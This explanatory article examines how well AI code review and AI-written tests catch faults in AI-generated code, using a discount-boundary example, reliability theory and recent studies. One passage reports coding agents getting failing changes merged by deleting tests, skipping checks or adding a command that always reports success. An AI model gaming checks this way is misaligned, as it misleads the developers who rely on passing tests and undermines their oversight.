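# AI code review and AI-written tests as checks on AI-generated code

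## How AI models review and test code that AI models wrote

In AI code review, a language model reads a proposed change to a program and comments on the problems it finds. AI-written tests are short programs, also produced by a language model, that run the code and compare its output with an expected answer. Software teams use both on code that people wrote and now also on code that a model wrote, sometimes the same model that does the checking. This raises the question of how much such a check adds.

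A coding model works from a specification, a description of what the code should do, usually in ordinary language. The model that writes the tests has to interpret the specification too. If both models misread it in the same way, the tests will not catch the resulting fault, a defect that makes the code behave differently from the specification on some input.

Take an online shop with a one-line specification: "Orders over $100 get a 10% discount." An order of exactly $100 is not over $100, so the customer should pay full price. A coding model writes this:

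```python
def total(amount):
    if amount >= 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

The symbol `>=` means "at least", so the function charges $90 for a $100 order. The function is wrong only at that price, which makes the bug easy to miss.

### From specification to merge

The shop's developer puts the specification into an issue, an entry in the project's task list on the code-hosting site GitHub, and assigns it to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub's own Copilot agent works in a temporary environment where it can change the code on a separate branch and run tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code). VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* lists the steps in the same order: assignment, analysis of the task and the repository,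 development, and pull request.

The agent typically also writes tests during development, runs them, reads the failures and edits until every test passes. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the same agent therefore chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports that the change is ready. Suppose the agent's test expects $90 for a $100 order. The test passes on the function above, which uses `>=`. If the agent had correctly written `>` instead, the test would fail, and the agent would have to decide whether to change the test or the code. It would introduce the bug if it changed the code to match the test.

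Agents do not always break correct code in response to an invalid test. In Sion and April's October 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received failure reports from many invalid tests, and none of its final programs became incorrect. Most of those tests crashed on every program, though, which makes them easier to recognize as invalid than a test that runs normally but expects the wrong price. Agents also sometimes get a failing change through by deleting tests, skipping checks or adding a shell command that always reports success, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of GitHub's advice to reviewers.

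The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code base that goes through review before anyone merges it. A model may already have reviewed the change. GitHub (2026) announced in February that its coding agent runs Copilot code review on its own changes, and revises them, before opening the pull request. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic review of opened pull requests to changes by bots, including its own agent. By May, agents were already taking part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, @IT reported.

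A review model mainly reads the diff (the lines that the change adds and removes) and any surrounding code its tools let it open. Copilot's reviewer also reads linked issues, which helps it flag code that looks reasonable in isolation but doesn't match the requirements, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In the discount example, the condition and the test agree with each other, so the diff alone doesn't reveal the mismatch with the requirements. Reading the issue could help the reviewer notice that `>=` conflicts with the word "over".

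The reviewer comments on particular lines. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, several agents examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against the code's behavior and filters out false positives, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. The remaining findings appear on the pull request, each with a severity label and the reasoning behind it. A good comment on the discount would be attached to the `if` line, carry the label for bugs to fix before merging, and include the reasoning that the issue grants the discount only above $100. By default, Anthropic's reviewer does not look for missing test coverage, so it may not report that the boundary is untested.

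Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks a change, so someone else has to decide whether to accept it. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub Copilot's approval count toward the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This feature is in preview and off by default. If it is on and a repository requires only one approval, Copilot can meet that requirement before any human has read the change. GitHub warns in its documentation that Copilot can miss problems and advises adding a human review.

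The person who reviews an agent's code usually works alone. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests and found that in 78.9% of them, one developer both reviewed the code and made any needed fixes. Their data run from May to July 2025, so habits may have shifted since. The code itself also gives the reviewer little help, because a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, however unsure it was when writing it (JetBrains, *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code*, 2026). A tired maintainer reading `amount >= 100` therefore has no cue in the text to stop there.

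### What a test consists of

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, often a single function. It has an input and an oracle. The input is what the test feeds to the code, here an order of $100. The oracle is the part that determines what the right output is, usually an assertion such as "the total equals 90". Two people, or two models, can pick the same input and disagree about the oracle:

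```python
assert total(100) == 90     # oracle from the misreading
assert total(100) == 100    # oracle from the specification
```

The shop's faulty function returns $90, so the test that expects $90 passes. The test that expects $100 fails, and the developer would learn of the fault from that failure. Both tests used a well-chosen input, and only the expected answer determined whether they caught the fault.

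Many test-writing tools treat the code's current behavior as correct and record it as the expected result, instead of taking that result from the specification. This produces a regression test, which is useful when a team rewrites working code and wants to detect any change in behavior. On the discount function, such a tool would run `total(100)`, get 90, and record 90 as the expected result. It would produce the $90 test without having misread anything. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) notes that most earlier techniques for generating tests with language models aim at regression tests, which cannot reveal a fault in the code they start from. If somebody later corrects `>=` to `>`, the regression test fails, which can make the correction look like a mistake.

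A test meant to find faults needs an oracle from outside the code, either the specification or a person who knows what the shop wants. According to @IT, GitHub advises asking for a test that fails before a fix and passes after it. The $100 test does this for the discount. The rule is good, but following it only shows that the test responds to the change. An agent that wrongly changed a correct `>` to `>=` could supply the $90 test, which would also fail before the change and pass after it.

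### Three ways a check can fail

Running a few possible tests on both versions of the function separates the cases.

| Test | Faulty code (`>=`) | Correct code (`>`) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $100 order costs $90 | passes | fails | confirms the fault |
| A $100 order costs $100 | fails | passes | detects the fault |
| A $150 order costs $135 | passes | passes | misses the fault |
| An $80 order costs $80 | passes | passes | misses the fault |
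| An order of −$5 produces an error | fails | fails | false alarm on correct code |

The $90 test contains a shared misreading, a wrong interpretation of the specification that appears both in the code and in the check on it. A test like this, which passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct version, is called a misguided test. It is worse than no test because it gives the developer a reason to believe the boundary is right. A review model can share the misreading just as easily. If it takes "over $100" to mean "$100 and up", it finds that the condition matches and leaves no comment. It is common for the same model to write and review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model for both tasks.

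The tests at $150 and $80 have correct oracles but miss the fault because they never exercise the faulty case. A model can leave such gaps even when it understands the specification. In Sion and April's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote correct code in all 15 runs, so there was no misreading for its tests to share, but the tests still had gaps. One specification required that the key that stops a retried payment from going through twice belong to the user rather than the login session. The model implemented this correctly every time but never tested it. When the researchers ran the model's tests on a version with a fault at that point, every test passed.

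A false alarm is a test failure or a review comment that reports a fault in correct code. The shop's specification doesn't mention negative orders, so a test that requires an error for −$5 can fail correct code. Most of the wrong oracles in Sion and April's study were of this type. They made up 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests written by separate verifier models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5). One such test required the service to accept passwords made of unencodable characters. Reviewers raise false alarms when they see too little of the program. In an example from GitHub, one of Copilot's reviewers warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, although a separate file already handled that case, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

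The $90 test is based on a misreading, so it passes faulty code if the coding model made the same mistake and fails correct code if it didn't.

### Measuring what a check catches

Researchers usually measure tests by their fault detection rate, which is the share of faulty programs on which at least one valid test fails. A test is valid if it passes on a correct version of the program. If researchers collect 20 faulty programs and the generated tests expose 5 of them, the rate is 25%. The −$5 test fails on both the faulty and correct versions of the shop's function, so it is invalid and doesn't count.

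A reviewer's recall is the share of real faults that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. If a batch of pull requests contains 10 faults, and a reviewer posts 8 comments, of which 6 identify different faults and 2 are false alarms, its recall is 60% (6 out of 10) and its precision is 75% (6 out of 8). GitHub got similar results when it tested the Balanced setting of Copilot review, which combines three AI reviewers with another that checks their findings. Help Net Security reported in December 2026 that 75% of comments in those tests pointed to real issues and that the reviewers caught an estimated 61% of issues.

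Recall is much the harder of the two to establish, because someone has to know how many faults there were. GitHub's ReviewBench, a benchmark of 219 pull requests, relies on a reference set of known issues. Its makers gathered candidates from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, then merged duplicates and judged each one against a common rubric, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). If all of those sources overlooked a fault, it is not in the set, so a reviewer that also overlooks it, perhaps because of a shared misreading, loses nothing on the main recall score.

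Recall and precision also pull against each other. A reviewer that comments on everything will find more faults and waste more time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, a real finding saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 75% chance of being right then saves an average of 37.5 minutes (45 − 5 − 2.5), while one with a 10% chance loses 8 (6 − 5 − 9). OpenAI's team accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust. That is sensible for a product people can switch off, but the lower recall probably hurts most in cases like the discount, where the reviewer would have to challenge the author's reading of a single word.

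A buyer can learn little from high precision alone about how many faults an AI reviewer misses. Anthropic's engineers judged less than 1% of its reviewer's findings incorrect, according to Techzine's *Claude Code gets tool for checking code*, from March 2026. That figure would be the same whether the reviewer had found 90% of the faults or 10%.

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing, measures none of these things. It is popular because a tool can compute it without being given any correct answers. The tests at $150 and $80 together run every line of the discount function, so coverage is 100%, but they detect no bugs. Coverage is still 100% if the misguided $90 test replaces the $150 one. Line coverage also can't score a reviewer's comments, since it only records which lines ran.

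Konstantinou and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in July 2026, with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% whether a model wrote tests after producing faulty code or from the task description alone. The fault detection rate was about 14% for tests written after faulty code and 25% for tests written from the description. Both rates are low partly because the researchers kept the faults that were hardest to expose. They also counted how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that its input made the faulty and correct programs give different outputs, regardless of which output the test asserted, as the $90 test does. Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates and often the lowest triggering rates, which suggests that the other tests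 were triggering faults but asserting the wrong outputs.

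## When a program and its check fail together

A check is useful to the extent that it is right where the code is wrong. Engineers ran into the problem of shared failures long before language models, with a technique called N-version programming. Several programmers separately write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The technique is appealing because two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million if their failures were independent, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it.

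Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that proviso in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from a specification whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had exposed, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The tests were different for each version, because a shared set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

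Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when fewer than 130 such inputs would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

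About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases once the computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled the case where the angle at the chosen point is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the common faults. Two people with the same gap in their knowledge of geometry can make the same mistake from a clear specification, so misreading it in the same way is only one source of shared failures.

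Similar training at one university doesn't explain the result either, since each common fault the researchers had analyzed involved programs from both universities. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Their original claim was limited to a single small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of outside programming experience. They said explicitly that N-version programming might still work, but less well than calculations that assume independent failures suggest.

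### Why independent programmers make the same mistakes

The year before, two NASA researchers had published a theory that accounts for this kind of result without any contact between the programmers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers who might have been hired whose program would fail on input *x*. If two of them are picked at random and work separately, the chance that both fail on that particular input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs the program will meet, this becomes

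*P*(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term, E[θ]², is the answer that independence gives. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programmers who work in complete isolation will therefore produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts, unless difficulty is perfectly even.

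Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the two coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The true figure is 26% (half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36). Tails on one coin is weak evidence that the 0.6 condition holds, which makes tails on the other a little more likely.

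A gap of one percentage point is small, but it widens when failures are rare. In a hypothetical population where about 99% of inputs cause no programmer to fail and the worst inputs cause 10% of programmers to fail, a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Eckhardt and Lee calculate that it would take 17 versions. They also show that voting can backfire, because on an input that most programmers would get wrong, each extra voter makes a wrong majority more likely.

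Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, such as different languages or design techniques. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, and the formula becomes

*P*(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>]·E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

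The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative when inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance would make the pair more reliable than two independent programs.

### The escape rate

The same algebra applies to a program and its check. Let *x* be one requirement in a specification, such as the price of a $100 order. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the code is wrong on it and *m*(*x*) the chance that the check would miss the fault. A fault escapes when the code is wrong and the check misses it. If the two happen independently for any given requirement, the escape rate is

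E[*f*·*m*] = E[*f*]·E[*m*] + Cov(*f*, *m*)

In a hypothetical project with 1,000 requirements, 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The code is wrong on 2% of the easy requirements, and the check misses 20% of those faults. On the hard requirements, the code is wrong on 40% and the check misses 80% of the faults.

| Requirements | Number | Code is wrong | Check misses | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 20% | 3.6 |
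| Hard | 100 | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 58 | 26% on average | 35.6 |

The code is wrong on 5.8% of requirements, and the check has an average miss rate of 26%. Multiplying the two gives a predicted escape rate of 1.5%. The true rate is 3.6%, more than twice as high, and 90% of the escapes come from the hard tenth of requirements.

The table also shows how a check can perform better in an evaluation than in use. Suppose researchers tested this check with seeded faults, which are faults deliberately put into correct code, and spread them evenly over the requirements. The check would catch 74% of them. It catches only 22, or 39%, of the 58 faults the coding model actually made, because those faults are concentrated where the check is weak.

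A check with the same average miss rate can catch many more faults if its weak spots differ from the program's. For example, a tester who is careless with routine cases but very good at boundaries might have a miss rate of 28% on the easy requirements and 8% on the hard ones. The average is still 26%, but only about 8 faults escape instead of 36. This is a case of negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. An average miss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a check unless you also know where the misses fall.

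### One misreading in both places

The escape formula assumes that, for any given requirement, the code's mistake and the check's miss are independent. That is reasonable if two people, or two separate sessions of a model, read the specification without seeing each other's work. The assumption fails when the code and the check both come from the same reading of the specification.

Go back to the shop's discount on orders "over $100". Suppose a model takes the phrase to include $100 in three readings out of ten, and its tests always try an order of exactly $100. If one session writes the code and another writes the tests from the specification, both misread it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If a single session settles on a reading and then writes both, the fault escapes 30% of the time. In both setups *f* and *m* are 0.3, so the formula gives 9% for both. The full version needs another term:

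*P*(fault escapes) = E[*f*]·E[*m*] + Cov(*f*, *m*) + E[*c*]

Here *c*(*x*) is the true chance of an escape on requirement *x* minus *f*(*x*)·*m*(*x*). In the single-session case, it is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21.

Writing the code and its check in the same session can make *c* positive. A test writer who reads faulty code first may also adopt its interpretation and write misguided tests. The error can also come from outside. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) mentions a manager who resolves an ambiguity wrongly and sends the same instruction to every team, so all the programs are wrong on the affected inputs. A mistaken comment on a GitHub issue would have the same effect if both the coding agent and the reviewer relied on it.

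Moving the check to a new session can reduce *c* to zero, but it doesn't change the covariance. If the model misread "over $100" every time, *f* and *m* would both be 1, *c* would be 0, and the check would always miss the fault, however many new sessions the team opened. A new session helps catch mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but catching consistent mistakes requires a checker that tends to make different ones, or a source of correct answers outside the model.

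### What repair leaves behind

This section has so far covered code that isn't changed after it is checked. When a coding agent rewrites the code until the tests pass, the mix of remaining faults changes.

In the example with 1,000 requirements, the tests expose about 22 of the 58 faults. Suppose the agent repairs those 22 correctly and breaks nothing else. The code now has about 36 faults, all of which the tests miss. The share of faults that come from hard requirements has risen from 69% to 90%. Running the same tests again will find none of the remaining faults, so the passing run that the agent reports at the end gives no information about them.

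Knight and Leveson suspected something similar in their data. One of their explanations for the large share of common faults was that compilers and ordinary testing remove unusual mistakes and leave those that reflect a real difficulty in the problem or a widespread misconception.

If the same model writes a second test suite in a new session, with the same miss rates as before, about 26 faults remain undetected. The first suite found 39% of the faults it faced, but the second finds only 26% of those left. Multiplying the average miss rates (26% of 26%) would have predicted about 4 undetected faults. Bringing in the boundary specialist after the first suite would leave about 4, even though its average miss rate is no better.

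Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two rounds of the same fault-finding procedure always leave at least as many faults as they would if the rounds found faults independently. They leave more if some faults are harder to find than others. The paper also shows that if two rounds of either of two different procedures would leave a program equally reliable, one round of each leaves it more reliable.

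They tried this out on data from an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, each seeded with eight faults. Of the students who took part, 27 looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by testing it. Some faults were easy for one group and nearly invisible to the other. In the second program, one fault escaped 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. The covariance for that program was negative, and the results were better than independence would give:

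| Checks applied to the second program | Faults expected to remain |
|---|---|
| Two rounds of code reading | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 32.9% |
| One round of each, if independent | 21.7% |
| One round of each, from the data | 17.9% |

In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, and one round of each method left 19.9% of the faults, compared with the 19.4% expected if the methods missed faults independently. The combination still left fewer faults than two rounds of either method. The checkers were human and the faults came from real signalling projects, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a language model's tests and reviews differ. But they show that reading code and running it can miss different faults, which is a reason to use both.

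A repair loop can also make the code and its check more alike. Popov and Littlewood analyze back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. If both versions give the same wrong answer, nobody notices. In the worst case, where the versions give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, the testing improves each version but not the reliability of the pair, and the two end up failing on exactly the same inputs.

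When an agent edits code and tests until they agree, it is comparing two answers to the same question. The code gives one answer, and the test's expected output gives another for a single input. The agent stops when the two match. This removes errors where only the code was wrong, but it can't catch those where the code and the test were wrong in the same way.

Using one test suite on several programs causes a related problem. Suppose two models each write the discount function with the `>=` fault, and half of all test suites include a $100 order with the right expected price. If each program gets its own suite, both keep the fault 25% of the time. If they share a suite, both keep it 50% of the time, because the suite catches either both faults or neither. A team that generates several candidate programs and filters them through one set of tests therefore can't treat agreement among the programs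 that pass as independent confirmation. Popov and Littlewood add that sharing may still be the better choice when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, since every test can then be run on every program.

### Do language models fail independently?

In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve language models to test whether models share failures the way the students did (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each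 combination of model, language and prompt produced 900 programs per problem.

The researchers had picked the 224 problems from a set of 1,651, leaving out those that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, with inputs from GPT-5-mini and expected outputs from solutions written by people. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had required an acceptance test. Another 40.2% were fully correct, and the remaining 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other test.

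Their measure of shared failure compares two programs at a time. If one program fails *F*<sub>1</sub> of *T* tests and the other fails *F*<sub>2</sub>, the overlap expected by chance is *F*<sub>1</sub>·*F*<sub>2</sub>/*T*. The statistic *Z* is the difference between the observed and expected overlap, divided by the standard deviation. A value near zero means that the failures overlap about as much as expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 2 of 10 tests, the expected overlap is 0.4 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.53. *Z* is then −0.75 if they have no failures in common and 3, the highest value possible with ten tests, if they fail the same two.

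The average *Z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and for a typical problem 65.9% of the pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39 and the share to 71.8%. Part of that rise may come from a larger number of tests, which allows higher values of *Z*. But a team most needs its check to differ from its code on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, and the programs were at least as aligned there as on ordinary tests.

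A high *Z* doesn't prove that two programs contain the same fault. The calculation treats all tests in a category as equally difficult, so tests that are hard for every program raise *Z*, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. *Z* may also understate how much the models have in common, because programs that share a fault can fail on different tests. Nogueira and colleagues found an example when they read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem about connections on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were laid out.

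The choice of model mattered most. Failures overlapped more between programs by the same model than between programs by different ones, especially on edge cases. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unusual approach. Telling the same model to "think differently" before it writes tests therefore probably won't help much. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least correlated pair, at 0.80. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, both weaker models, scored 2.40.

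The researchers then calculated how much the overlap reduces the gain from majority voting. They counted a group of programs as reliable on a problem if a majority of them passed every test, and divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced.

| Programs voting | Reliability | Share of the independent gain, all groups | Same model only | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
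| 1 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but it would have reached roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Groups drawn from a single model got about a quarter of the gain they would have had with independent failures. Going from three programs to five barely changed that share in any column, so extra votes did not make up for the correlation. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. Here, a better model was a better use of a budget than voting among several programs.

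None of the twelve models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to stronger models. The contest problems date from 2021 and may have been in some models' training data. They also have precise specifications with one correct behavior. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, and that failures should be less independent in ordinary software, where requirements are vague. That seems likely for misreadings, which need some vagueness. Because the specifications in this study were precise, the correlation came mostly from shared weaknesses in reasoning, like the cosine mistake in 1986.

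### Choosing the same wrong answer

A program and its test can both be wrong on the same input but give different answers. If the code returns $90 and the test expects $95, and both are wrong, the test still fails and someone looks into it. It is worse when both have the same wrong answer, because the test then passes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree on a wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option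 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite with code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. These findings can both be true because the studies used different measures. In the coding study, weak models shared simple faults that strong ones avoided. For example, four of the twelve models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly on one group of tests. In a multiple-choice exam, the questions that a strong model still gets wrong may be the ones with a single highly plausible wrong option. Neither result shows whether today's best models are becoming more or less alike in the coding errors they make.

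The rate that Kim and colleagues report also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, 10 of them in common, and choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10. Kim and colleagues' rate is 60%. The newer measure is 20%, because at least one model was wrong on 30 questions. The newer measure is closer to what a developer wants to know, since a second model that gets the question right would expose the mistake.

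Kim and colleagues came closest to studying a check when they had models grade other models, using each grader's own answers as the answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. This overrating was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly. In a code review, the first kind of grading error would be a missed fault and the second a false alarm.

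Still, Nogueira and colleagues compared programs with programs, and Kim and colleagues compared choices on the same exam question, including when one model graded another. Writing a test is a different task from writing the code. A programmer may forget the 180-degree case when working out a general rule for three points on a line, but a tester can draw three points in a row and see what the answer should be. That would make *f* and *m* less correlated than the faults in two programs. But test writers and reviewers usually see the code, which can raise the correlation, whereas the models in these studies never saw each other's work. Comparisons of reviewers, such as Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), measure how much overlap there is between the planted errors that different models find, which again leaves out the faults a coding model makes by itself.

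To estimate Cov(*f*, *m*), an experiment would need to have a model write code, leave in the faults the model makes on its own, and record for each requirement whether the code was wrong and whether the check would have missed the fault.

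## Experiments in which the model sees faulty code before writing tests

A model that can see the code can work through it to get a test's expected output, which gives $90 for the shop's $100 order. To arrive at $100, the model has to read "over $100" in the specification, notice that the code disagrees, and decide that the code is wrong. Its training probably makes it more likely to write a test that agrees with the code, because a language model predicts what is likely to follow the text it is given, and in most of the software it learned from, the tests presumably agree with the code.

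A model's tendency to write tests that match the code it has seen is one source of *c*, the term in the escape formula for the extra risk that arises when the code and its check depend on each other. Researchers can measure this tendency by giving a model the same task with and without the faulty code and comparing the tests it writes.

### First measurements in 2024

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models wrote tests for small Python tasks from the task description alone, from a correct or faulty program alone, or from the description and one of the programs together. Averaged over three benchmarks, tests written from the description alone detected 69% of the faulty programs. The figure was 63% for tests written from the description and the faulty code, and 42%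 for tests written from the faulty code alone.

Models were also less misled by faulty code when they had written it themselves. Seeing a faulty program instead of a correct one reduced the share of valid tests by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere, but by 8.5 points when the model had written it. The smaller drop doesn't show that a model tests its own work well, because a model that has misunderstood the task may write wrong tests whichever program it sees, which would also make the drop smaller.

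*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini, on code from 24 Java projects, some of it with seeded faults. The models had to write assertions or judge existing ones. Their assertions mostly matched what the code did, not what it was supposed to do, though the models did better when test and variable names hinted at the code's purpose.

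The design of a testing tool can cause the same problem whichever model it uses. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) examined tools such as CoverUp and Codium's CoverAgent, which are designed to produce tests that pass on the current code. A test that exposes a fault in that code has to fail, so these tools reject the test. On the discount function, such a tool would discard the correct $100 test and keep the incorrect $90 one.

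### Faults that language models made

By July 2026, Konstantinou and colleagues had begun studying faults made by the coding models themselves. They used three public Python benchmarks. HumanEval+ has 164 short problems, MBPP has 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder tasks that together use 139 software libraries. Each task comes with a description, a correct solution and reference tests.

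Each of the study's five models wrote ten solutions per task, at a setting that encourages variety. The researchers kept programs that gave a wrong output on at least one reference test, but dropped any that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. If several were left for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest. The remaining faults therefore tended to appear on few inputs, like the discount fault, which appears only at $100.

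The models then wrote tests for these programs in fresh sessions, where they saw the description alone, the code alone, or both. In another condition, the researchers imitated an ordinary coding session, in which a user asks for a program, receives it, and then asks for tests. They inserted the stored faulty program as the model's reply, so that every condition used the same faults. The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they weren't told to make failing tests pass. Any drop in fault detection therefore came from how the models wrote the tests, not from a filter like the one that Mathews and Nagappan criticized.

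The 14% detection rate given earlier comes from this coding session, and the 25% rate comes from the description alone. All five models did worse in the coding session, by about 8 percentage points (Llama 3.3 70B) to 18 points (GPT-4.1-mini), and each difference was statistically significant.

Starting a new session didn't help if the models could still see the faulty code. When they received both the description and the code in a new session, their fault detection rate was 13.2 points lower on average than with the description alone, about the same loss as in the continuous session. A developer who pastes the code into a new chat to get independent tests probably gains very little.

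In the 2026 study, adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any model. In the 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, adding the description raised detection from 42% to 63%. The choice of faults may explain why the results conflict. Huang and colleagues picked a faulty program at random for each task, whereas the 2026 study kept the program whose fault was hardest to expose. A model can easily see that code contradicts the description if the code fails on most inputs, but a fault that affects a single boundary value is much easier to overlook.

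The researchers also tried three prompting techniques that are supposed to make models more careful:

| How the model wrote tests with the code in view | Average loss compared with the description alone |
|---|---|
| Directly, from the description and the code | 13.2 points |
| After reasoning step by step | 13.4 points |
| With a round of questions to check its own tests | 13.4 points |
| After summarizing the code | 15.5 points |

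None of these methods restored the fault detection lost when the model saw the faulty code. Step-by-step reasoning helps a model work out what the code does, but tracing the faulty discount function more accurately still gives the wrong result of $90. Self-checking has a similar weakness if the model checks its tests against the faulty code.

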